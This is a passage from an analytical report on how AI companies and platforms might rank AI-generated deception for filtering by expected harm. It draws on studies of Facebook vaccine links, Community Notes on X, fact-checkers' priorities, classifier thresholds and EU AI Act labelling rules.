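Investment fraud is a partial exception. Scammers often find victims through social media, including adverts and fake celebrity endorsements, whose views a platform can count. According to the FBI, they then quickly move the victim to a messaging app. The number of reposts a fake endorsement gets may have little to do with how much money the scammers take from victims.

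### Recordings and screenshots do get shared

People do share recordings of calls and screenshots of chatbot answers, and the robocall was national news by the next day. But the headlines called it fake, so people who first heard about the message in the news got a correction with it, unlike the voters who had answered the call. Counting those shares as harm would mean counting warnings as harm, and some of the warnings probably reached voters before the polls opened.

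Publicity may still have suited Kramer. He later claimed he had wanted to show the need for regulation, and he told investigators he had chosen the former party chair partly for their media contacts. The FCC also argued that the calls risked damaging public faith in elections, and news coverage could spread that harm. Sharing could add to the damage, but a voter who believed the call could have stayed home without anyone sharing it.

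The findings on reposts apply to screenshots of chatbot answers that people upload, but not to answers that stay in private chats. The posted answers are also a poor sample of the private ones. If a chatbot tells a user that aliens have swapped her insulin, she will probably post the answer because it is funny. If it gives her a wrong but plausible dose, she may never find out. An AI company that judged its model by viral screenshots would therefore miss the believable errors.

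Resharing can also affect private answers indirectly. When a false claim goes viral, more people are likely to ask a chatbot whether it is true, and Full Fact's tests suggest that some of them will get the wrong answer. Reposts of the claim could therefore help an AI company predict which questions people will ask. They would not help it predict a question that only one customer has, such as whether her batch of insulin is safe.

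## Vaccine stories on Facebook and harm measured by views

An estimate of the expected harm from a public post can use the number of views in place of the number of people contacted. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated harm this way in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, published in Science. Their study covers links about COVID-19 vaccines in early 2021, not AI-generated content, but it is the clearest measurement so far of spread and harm for the same posts.

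### How the estimate works

Allen, Watts and Rand started with two survey experiments, described in VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after seeing the post, they said how willing they were to get vaccinated. Seeing one piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the effect varied a lot from piece to piece.

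The second experiment tested 90 widely shared articles about vaccines on another 10,122 people. A separate group rated how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which political party it favoured, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the health rating consistently predicted how much a headline changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. False headlines tended to lower intentions more, but falsity made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for how harmful a headline made the vaccine seem.

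The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). These were the vaccine links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times in the first three months of 2021. Facebook's data showed how many views each link had. In outline, the calculation is:

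change in intentions per user = sum over all links of (views × predicted effect per view) ÷ number of users

Facebook had about 233 million users in the US.

### Milder stories did more damage in total

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions more per view than other links did, but they got only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, or 0.3%. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that flagged links lowered intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged sceptical stories lowered them by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

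A drop of 0.05 points among 233 million users is equivalent to about 117,000 people deciding against the vaccine. The flagged links got 8.7 million views, so that is 1.3 people per 100 views, close to the 1.5 in the first experiment. The unflagged stories' drop of 2.28 points is equivalent to about 5.3 million people. Allen (2024) writes in *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale* that mainstream articles about rare deaths after vaccination got hundreds of millions of views. If the unflagged sceptical stories got 800 million views in total, for example, they dissuaded about 0.7 people per 100 views, half the rate of the flagged links.

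The most viewed link was a news story about a Florida doctor who died about two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine. Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024) explains that the South Florida Sun Sentinel published the story and the Chicago Tribune republished it. The Tribune's headline called the doctor "healthy" and said that the government was investigating his death. The article said that the authorities had not linked the death to the vaccine, but many Facebook users would have seen only the headline. HuffPost reported that a medical examiner later ruled the vaccine's role inconclusive.

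The story got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. It would have done more harm than all of them if it had discouraged just over two in every 1,000 viewers from getting vaccinated. Facebook prepared a report showing that the story was its most viewed US link of the quarter, but decided not to publish the report at the time, according to Michigan Public (2021).

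### A story can be both accurate and damaging

The links that did the most harm per view also had few views, which seems to fit the 2023 finding that harmful tweets got fewer retweets. But Allen, Watts and Rand attribute the low view count partly to Facebook demoting posts that fact-checkers flag, so some of the gap in views may be due to that filter. Even without demotion, the flagged links would have done less damage than the sceptical stories, unless demotion had cut their views by about 98%.

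The doctor story was easy to believe because the events it described had happened. Fact-checkers had no false claim to flag, and the story ran in a reputable newspaper with a large audience. Someone grading links one at a time would probably rate a claim about microchips in vaccines as more harmful. Sorting by views alone wouldn't isolate the damaging stories either, because most of the 2.7 billion views went to links that did not discourage vaccination.

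Believability therefore seems to have mattered differently than in the 2023 study. Accuracy helped a story avoid the filter, but plausible headlines were not consistently better at changing intentions.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such a story misinformation. The American Psychological Association gives it as a prime example, while the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Science that the label isn't useful here. Kate Starbird, who studies election rumours, objects to judging items individually, because a disinformation campaign can consist mostly of true stories that somebody has chosen to amplify. Van der Linden and Kyrychenko (2024) note in *A broader view of misinformation reveals potential for intervention*, a commentary published with the study, that the importance of distinguishing false from misleading content had "remained unquantified".

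Allen and Rand suggest a way around the argument in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*. Researchers could decide what counts as misleading by testing how content changes people's beliefs. Which belief they test matters a lot. If the Northgate pharmacy had to recall its insulin, an accurate notice would stop customers from injecting it just as a hoax would, so a test of what customers intend to do would score the two the same. A test of beliefs could distinguish them, because only the hoax would leave customers with a false belief. For the doctor story, researchers would test whether readers came away thinking that the vaccine had killed him.

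### Facebook's own formula

Facebook had published a similar calculation in 2018. Its head of data analytics, Schultz, in *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, gave it as:

total impact = views of violating content × impact of violating content per view

Schultz wrote that Facebook could easily count views but could not compare impacts numerically. He asked how anyone could compare the severity of terrorist propaganda with that of images of child sexual abuse. Facebook instead sorted content into categories and dealt with the most dangerous first, like an emergency room. For example, it would remove any naked image that broke its rules but would give priority to one that a man had posted to take revenge on a former partner.

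Within each category, Facebook tracked prevalence, the share of all views that went to rule-breaking content. It estimated this by sampling posts in proportion to their views. Prevalence counts every view within a category equally, so it can't show if one kind of vaccine story does twice as much damage per view as another.

Allen, Watts and Rand supplied the missing number by measuring everything against one outcome, the intention to get vaccinated. That puts the microchip claim and the doctor story on the same scale, but it doesn't solve Schultz's problem. No survey can establish how many missed vaccinations are as bad as one revenge image, so somebody has to choose those weights. For some categories, such as images of child abuse, researchers couldn't ethically run the experiment at all.

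Facebook's formula also counts only content that breaks its rules. A true story in the Chicago Tribune presumably broke none, so its total impact under the formula would be zero, despite 54.9 million views. Removing such stories would clearly restrict free expression. Scheffler (2024) quotes Allen, Watts and Rand, who call the choice between free expression and preventing harm "an extremely challenging normative question".

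### How far to trust the numbers

The experiments measured what people said they would do just after reading a headline. The researchers used existing data on how often such intentions turn into action to convert the 2.28 points into about 3 million missed vaccinations, a figure Allen calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate. That figure would be too high if the effect wore off before people had a chance to get vaccinated. In the British persuasion experiments, less than half the effect of a nine-minute conversation remained after a month, and a headline may well be easier to forget.

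Adding up the effects of every view probably exaggerates the total too. The average user had about 12 views of vaccine links in those three months, and a fifth frightening headline is unlikely to change as many minds as the first. Survey participants also had to look at the headline, while Facebook users could scroll past it.

The total may also be too high because of how the researchers chose the stories. Iyer (2024), in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*, explains that the total covers only links that induced hesitancy, an effect the researchers had to predict for most links. Some neutral stories will have been included by mistake, while stories that the model wrongly classified as reassuring were left out. The predictions are based on 130 headlines, so each tested headline stands for about 100 links.

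These problems make the estimates of 2.28 points and 3 million uncertain, but they cast less doubt on the ranking. For the flagged links to have done as much damage, the sceptical stories' effect per view would have to be 46 times smaller than estimated, with the flagged links' effect unchanged.

The study covers links but not videos, photographs or plain text posted directly on Facebook, so VaccineNation describes the total as a lower bound. This omission matters for AI-generated content because most of the AI-generated posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied had an image or video.

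Average effects can also miss rare but severe harm. Nyhan points to Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about children held captive under a Washington pizza restaurant. Millions of people came across it, and one of them took a gun to the restaurant and fired three shots. An experiment with a few thousand participants has almost no chance of including such a person.

In *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) fitted an epidemic model to recorded vaccinations and cases in US counties from February to August 2021. They measured each county's exposure using 2.2 million antivaccine tweets and the pattern of retweets between counties. They estimate that the tweets led about 750,000 people to refuse vaccination, which caused at least 29,000 extra cases and 430 deaths.

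The estimate supports the idea that posts can change behaviour on another platform, but it is weaker causal evidence than an experiment would provide. The exposure measure divides by a county's population, so small counties will tend to score high. The model allows counties to start with different levels of hesitancy but assumes that causes other than tweets increase it at the same rate everywhere. If hesitancy grew faster in small counties for some other reason, the model could wrongly count that growth as an effect of tweets. Bollenbacher and colleagues found no effect when they shuffled the exposure data between counties, but shuffling would also have removed the link between exposure and population.

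### Applying the method to AI-generated content

No study seems to have multiplied the measured effect of AI-generated deception by the number of views it got. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends considering the reach of AI misinformation, how fast it spreads and whether its effects can be reversed, as well as how often a model's output is false.

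The closest calculation concerns political persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with two Claude models to videos of people arguing for a policy, including real campaign adverts. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos among people exposed to them. After adding the cost of reaching voters, Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 using traditional methods.

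A campaign can easily buy more adverts but would struggle to get millions of voters to talk to its chatbot, so the chatbots' lower cost did not make them a large threat. Both models are now old, and chatbots have far more users than in early 2025, so reaching voters this way may have become easier. The study also tested policy arguments rather than false claims.

In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 items that Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. All of them may have involved AI, but the fact-checkers were certain of this for only 33. For each item, the researchers asked whether it was substantially misleading and on a topic that mattered, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people could and would act on it. They concluded that 46 items (41%) could cause or contribute to real harm.

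Of the other 66 items, 24 failed because too few people seemed to believe them. One of these, a video of a cruise ship dumping sewage at sea, got more than 1.8 million views but mostly sceptical responses. Another six failed because the people who believed them could not or would not act. An AI image of Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire was harmless by this reasoning, because people in Dubai knew it was false and people elsewhere had nothing to act on. If that is right, the similar video that got tens of millions of views may have put few people in danger.

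These are yes-or-no judgements based partly on how people responded online, and people who comment may not be typical of people who watch. An experiment could replace the judgements with measured effects, and researchers already have view counts for thousands of AI-generated posts on X. A first attempt would need a single topic with a clear outcome, such as fake videos of doctors recommending supplements. Researchers could show people a sample of the videos, ask whether they would buy the product or stop taking their medicine, and multiply the change by the number of views. If they included every kind of AI fake, from cats to missile strikes, they would face Schultz's problem of comparing harms that have no common unit.

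## Which AI outputs to filter first

Nobody has measured the harm per view of AI-generated deception, but companies still have to decide what to check first. They could start with the content that will spread furthest, the content that is most harmful, or the content with the highest expected harm.

Based on the 2023 figures, filtering by spread alone would prioritize the Northgate pharmacy's wrong closing time over the false insulin recall. It would also catch a lot of satire, which got more reposts than any other topic in Drolsbach and colleagues' data, and 59% more than similar posts on miscellaneous subjects.

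Ranking outputs by expected harm can separate the false recall from the post about aliens swapping the insulin, while ranking by harm alone would give them the same priority.

### How much more harmful a post has to be

Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two posts, one rated harmful and the other harmless. Posts rated harmless can still do a little damage, such as a wasted afternoon. The harmful post should go first if:

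harmful post's views × its harm per view > harmless post's views × its harm per view

Dividing both sides by the harmful post's views and the harmless post's harm per view shows how many times more harmful each view has to be:

break-even = harmless post's views ÷ harmful post's views

Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that harmful tweets got 0.59 times as many retweets as similar harmless ones. If views are proportional to retweets, the break-even is 1 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.7, so the harmful tweet deserves priority if each view of it does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a view of the other. The table repeats the calculation with other figures from the two studies.

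| Measure | Harmful posts' reach, relative to harmless ones | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets, 2021–22, similar accounts | 0.59 | 1.70 |
| Retweets, 2021–22, raw averages | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| Reposts, 2023–25, high harm against low | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Views, 2023–25, high harm against low | 0.92 | 1.09 |

If the break-even is below 1, the harmful post should be filtered first even if each view of it does somewhat less damage than a view of the harmless one. Harmful posts therefore always go first on the later repost figures. On the later view figures, which are the most relevant to expected harm, the break-even is about 1.09 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.03 to 1.15).

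The studies conflict on whether harmful posts spread more or less, but this hardly affects which outputs to filter first. Even a 1.7-fold difference in spread is tiny compared with the difference in harm between missing a pharmacy's opening hours and going without insulin. It could only change the order of two posts that are about equally serious, such as a wrong closing time and a wrong bus timetable.

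An AI company usually doesn't know which account will post an output, so the raw averages suit it better than a comparison of similar accounts. A platform can do better than either by using real view counts once it has them. If the wrong closing time has 500,000 views and the insulin recall has 500, the recall has to do more than 1,000 times as much harm per view to go first. It might, but that is no longer obvious.

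### Why believable and harmful content comes first

Believability affects expected harm in two ways. It may change how many people see a post, and it changes how many of those people the post can hurt:

harm per view = share of viewers who believe the post × harm to each believer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a believable post convinces 20% of its viewers and an implausible one convinces 2%. Suppose also that a harmful claim does ten units of damage to each believer and a harmless one does one unit. The table shows the resulting harm per view multiplied by each study's estimate of reach, with reach set to 1 for an implausible, harmless post.

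| Post | Harm per view | Expected harm, 2023 retweets | Expected harm, later reposts | Expected harm, later views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable and harmful | 2.00 | 3.72 | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Believable only | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Harmful only | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Posts that are both believable and harmful come first in every column, by a wide margin. This ranking doesn't depend much on the invented numbers. Such a post outranks a believable harmless one whenever the difference in harm exceeds the break-even. With the later view figures, it also outranks an implausible harmful one if it convinces at least 10% more of its viewers. With the 2023 figures, it does so even if it convinces no more of them.

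These studies don't clearly show which group to filter second if capacity remains after the top group. The 2023 figures support filtering believable harmless posts next, the later repost figures support filtering implausible harmful ones, and the later view figures show a tie.

How much a company gains by considering believability as well as harm depends on its content. In the Birdwatch sample, nearly all harmful tweets were also believable, so under the assumptions above, a reviewer who picked only believable harmful tweets would address just 3% more expected harm per tweet than one who picked harmful tweets at random.

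Gemma 3 rated 77% of AI-generated posts as low in believability. If that share also applies to the harmful ones, filtering the believable harmful posts first would address about three times as much expected harm per post as filtering harmful posts regardless of believability. GPT-4 Turbo rated only 32% as low in believability, which would reduce the gain to about 40%.

### How Meta and fact-checkers set priorities

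Meta explains in *How Meta prioritizes content for review* (2024) that software removes most rule-breaking posts and people review the unclear cases. Three factors decide which cases reviewers see first: how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline (severity), how quickly people are sharing it (virality), and how likely it is to break Meta's rules.

Severity and virality roughly match the two parts of expected harm. However, Meta looks at the speed of sharing, and the later data from X show that reposts and views can move in opposite directions. Meta does not publish how it combines the factors. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on user-reported posts, many of which were trivial or broke no rule.

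Meta's list does not include believability. Meta's software might still account for it when it assesses severity, by treating a claim that nobody would believe as unlikely to cause harm. If it doesn't, the alien insulin post would rank alongside the false recall whenever people shared both equally fast. The likelihood of breaking a rule can't replace believability, because an absurd lie can break a rule and a misleading true story, like the one about the Florida doctor, may not.

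Fact-checkers consider believability. For *Misinformation as a harm*, Sehat, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers in 15 countries. All gave priority to claims that could cause physical harm, but few had a systematic way of choosing. They mostly relied on discussion and individual judgement, and some felt pressure from platforms that paid them per fact-check. One described the logic of expected harm, in which even a small harm adds up if enough people act on a claim.

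The researchers turned the interviews and earlier research into a questionnaire called FABLE, after the first letters of its five dimensions.

| Dimension | A claim is more urgent if it |
|---|---|
| Fragmentation | feeds distrust between groups or in institutions over time |
| Actionability | pushes people towards directly harmful acts |
| Believability | is convincing to a particular community |
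| Likelihood of spread | will reach more people in more places |
| Exploitativeness | plays on fear or targets vulnerable people |

FABLE judges believability for a specific community, whereas the studies of X asked about a general audience. This suits cases like the New Hampshire robocall, which had to convince only local Democrats. The key questions for believability include whether good information refuting the claim is easy to find and whether the person posting it has many followers. The number of followers is also a key question for likelihood of spread, so it can be counted twice.

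FABLE doesn't produce a single score, and one of the four experts who tried it warned against adding up its dimensions. The way expected harm is calculated supports that warning, because a claim that nobody believes can't do harm through belief, however dangerous it would otherwise be. Multiplying danger by believability gives such a claim a score of zero, while adding the two could still give it a high score. Distrust between groups is harder to capture by multiplying, because it can build up from many posts that do no measurable damage individually.

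The questionnaire takes time to go through, so it would suit a company writing instructions for a classifier better than a reviewer with hundreds of posts waiting. Sehat and colleagues also acknowledge that a test with four experts is not robust.

### What an AI company can judge before there is an audience

An AI company has to choose which outputs to filter first by their severity, plausibility and scale of production. It can almost never predict how many people will see a particular output. One prompt from a Russian operator led to a tweet with 57 views and another with more than 150,000. Scale is easier to detect, because a request for forty restaurant reviews in forty voices, or a script that requests false stories in batches, suggests that somebody intends to publish a lot.

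Severity should count for more than plausibility in deciding which outputs to filter first, because different models give the same text widely different plausibility ratings and the company often doesn't know who will read it. High plausibility is a good reason to filter a dangerous output sooner, but an output's seeming implausible is a poor reason to let it through, especially if it is a fraud or a chatbot answer, which has to convince only one person.

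The company can use a classifier to block an output before the user gets it. Whether it should depends on how sure the classifier is and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the output is deceptive, H the harm that blocking a deceptive output would prevent, and C the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking does more good than harm if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H)

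If a fake insulin recall would do 99 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, the company should block it at any probability above 1%. If a fake celebrity photograph would do only a third as much damage as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 75%. A single threshold for all deceptive content would therefore be too lax for some requests and too strict for others.

The harm from wrongful refusals also adds up, because legitimate requests are far more common than deceptive ones. A pharmacist announcing a real recall would use almost the same words as a hoaxer. For such requests, a warning or a question about the purpose may be better than a refusal.

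A monitor that randomly samples outputs for later review is good at finding large operations but nearly useless against a single severe output, which a blocking classifier has to catch. Suppose the monitor picks one output in 1,000. LKM, the French agency behind the fake local news sites, published at least 8,913 articles. If each article came from one output, the sample would contain about nine of them, and the chance of picking at least one would be 99.99%. The chance of picking a single fake recall notice would be 0.1%.

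A fake local news story may look ordinary, so to recognise the operation behind it, the reviewer needs to see what else the account has requested. A review that starts from one suspicious output can then lead to a decision about the whole account.

Companies can review a larger share of the outputs that a classifier rates as somewhat risky, but they should also review a small random sample of the rest. Otherwise they won't learn what the classifier misses. If reviewers check one in 10,000 of the outputs that it passed and find two deceptive ones, the best estimate is that it missed 20,000. With only two finds, the true number could be several times higher or lower, but the company would at least know that the classifier was missing some deceptive outputs.

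### What a platform can do with early spread

A platform can watch a post's views grow and step in when they pass a limit. The limit should be lower for more severe content. If a view of one post does 100 times as much harm as a view of another, a platform that reviews the milder post at 100,000 views should review the more severe one at 1,000.

Waiting gives the platform a better forecast but leaves it less to prevent, because only future views count:

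harm prevented = remaining views × harm per view × share of that harm the action prevents

*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,074 posts in spring 2023, of which 6,753 got a displayed note. The study compared each post with a displayed note to a weighted average of posts that had been spreading in the same way but never got one.

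| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −45.7% | −11.4% |
| Likes | −43.5% | −13.0% |
| Replies | −22.9% | −7.3% |
| Views | −14.0% | −5.7% |

Notes strongly reduce reposting but have little effect on how many people see a post. The two figures for views imply that the average post had already received about 59% of its views when its note appeared. Notes can still reduce harm by changing what later viewers believe, an effect that view counts don't measure.

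Notes reduce a post's spread much more when they appear early. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut a post's lifetime reposts by 24.7%. The reduction was about 4% for notes that took between one and two days, and practically zero for later ones. Posts with very late notes gained more views afterwards than similar posts, perhaps because the notes drew attention to them.

A larger study found a stronger effect on reposts. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) use 237,180 posts to estimate that notes reduced later spread by 61.2%. An earlier version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, reports that notes also doubled the odds that users deleted their posts, but says notes might be too slow for the most viral stage. The effect on users' habits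 seems weaker, as a 2026 paper reports in its title, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*.

Estimates of the delay vary with the posts and the period:

- *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that posts got their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours, because some notes took far longer.
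- For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before it got a verdict.
- *Fact-check?* looked at posts that users had asked Grok to check. When such a post got a displayed note, it typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

Research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 13.5% of helpful notes were in place by the time a post reached its half-life. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared as more ratings came in.

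AI note writers have not made the verdicts much faster. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, covers September 2025 to March 2026. Users saw 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones, but the median wait for a verdict was about six hours for both. The median wait had fallen to about five hours by early 2026.

Community Notes on X is now short of ratings. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Total ratings therefore grew by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03), so X also has to decide what to review first.

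The R Street Institute suggests sending raters to notes by writers whose earlier notes usually succeeded. It estimates that rating 7,040 neglected AI-written notes would put about 6,200 more on display. This would increase the number of corrections, but not necessarily the harm they prevent. AI-written notes that mention satire or jokes reached users 25.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for those about war and conflict. A system that favoured likely successes could therefore correct jokes before fake war footage. It would be better to rank notes by their chance of success multiplied by the expected harm of the post.

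### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels seem to work better when they explain what is wrong. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 36 posts to 1,810 Americans, who trusted notes with an explanation more than simple warning flags. The notes also helped them identify misleading posts. The explanation seemed to matter more than who wrote it. *Trust the crowd*, a study of claims about homelessness, similarly found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones.

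The results for AI images are less encouraging. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, showed 1,018 Dutch adults a post with a false AI image about climate change or immigration. The post had an AI label, a fact-check label, a community note or no label. All three labels described the image as AI-generated and the claim as misleading.

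Participants who saw no label rated the image's credibility 3.72 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages with labels were between 3.33 and 3.50, with community notes lowest. These differences were all in the expected direction but not statistically significant, though groups of about 250 people could be too small to detect a small effect. For the immigration images alone, community notes lowered belief in the false claim from 3.31 to 2.56, a statistically significant drop. The AI and fact-check labels had no clear effect on either topic.

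A platform therefore can't assume that labeling a dangerous fake is enough. When severe content is spreading quickly, demoting the post until a person has checked it would prevent more views than waiting for a note, and the platform can reverse the demotion if the post is genuine.

### Should companies filter harmless fakes?

Harmless fakes rank low on expected harm, but that calculation counts only the direct damage from each post. One argument for acting on them is that they make people doubt real images. Weikmann and colleagues cite research linking visual disinformation to a loss of trust in images and in news on social media. Researchers raised the same concern about fake footage from the war with Iran. If falling for the fake video of rabbits on a trampoline leads someone to dismiss a genuine video of an air strike, the fake has caused indirect harm.

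This evidence concerns fakes that deceived people or were meant to, so it doesn't show that obvious AI art has the same effect. Labels could also add to the doubt. Weikmann and colleagues mention a study in which labelling journalism as AI-generated made people more sceptical of it even when it was accurate.

Accounts can also use harmless fakes to build an audience. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) documents pages that did this, apparently for profit or attention. The most viewed Fish Food tweet got about 0.25 views per follower. At that rate, an account that gained 100,000 followers with fake cat pictures could expect about 25,000 views for each later post, including any that promoted a fraud.

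A single picture doesn't show whether its creator has such plans, and most people who post AI cats presumably don't. A platform could instead watch for accounts that change name, owner or subject after growing quickly. The "Kenya Watchtower" page, formerly "Farmtown5", would have stood out at least for its change of name. This approach would target harmful uses of an audience without punishing everyone who built one.

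Harmless posts can also support a harmful story. A Ukrainian fact-checker interviewed for *Misinformation as a harm* gave the example of a doctored picture of the boxer Mike Tyson in a T-shirt with an anti-vaccination emblem. It could pass as a joke, but it could also suggest that a celebrity opposed vaccines. A filter that analyzes only the picture can't easily predict how people will take it.

The main argument against filtering harmless fakes is that the filter will often hit jokes and legitimate art. Evidence on this comes from X's AI note writers, which are allowed to write notes only on posts they consider misleading. When raters rejected an AI-written note, they gave the reason that the post didn't need one in 50.6% of their ratings, compared with 42.4% for human-written notes. R Street Institute describes AI writers that correctly identified a meme character but missed the joke, or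 fact-checked a clip that was plainly entertainment. It estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours over seven months concluding that AI-written notes were unnecessary.

Those mistakes wasted only volunteers' time, because other people could reject the notes. When a classifier blocks an output, no one else is there to reject its mistakes, and the user may never learn why the request failed. AI-image detectors would add their own errors, since most of their flags on typical platform images could be wrong.

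Satire does fool some people, however. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts most when they flagged altered media or misleading satire, which suggests that many users share such posts without realising they are fake. A label would help these users while leaving the joke available to everyone else. Labelling is therefore a better default than blocking for harmless fakes, except when an account shows signs of preparing something worse.

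### Company rules and the law

AI companies' published rules on deception mostly depend on the user's purpose, not on how many people the output might reach. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit fraud, scams, spam, impersonation, election interference and political campaigning. Anthropic's policy, revised in September 2025, prohibits uses that deceive voters or disrupt democratic processes. Google's December 2024 policy prohibits misleading uses but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

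AI companies differ in how their frameworks for severe risks treat persuasion. These frameworks set out what a developer must do when a model becomes dangerously capable. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included persuasion among its tracked risk categories. OpenAI dropped the category in the April 2025 revision and left persuasion to its usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse, such as influence operations.

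By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Such thresholds apply to a model's capabilities, so a company can't use them to decide which outputs to check first.

Platforms now rely more on their users to check facts. Weikmann and colleagues note that Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end professional fact-checking in the US and move to community notes. The delays and shortage of raters on X are therefore relevant to Facebook and Instagram too.

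AI labelling has been a legal duty in the European Union since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains the article's two main requirements for generated content. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its outputs in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use such systems must tell people when they are looking at a deepfake or at certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

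Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their outputs. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code with practical steps for complying.

The Act makes some allowance for harmless uses. Disclosures on evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works must not spoil the audience's enjoyment. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds that media companies signing the code can rely on their existing editorial procedures to meet these conditions.

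Machine-readable marks could give platforms a cheaper and more reliable signal than image detectors. But both show only whether AI made the content, so platforms would still have to judge its believability, harm and reach.
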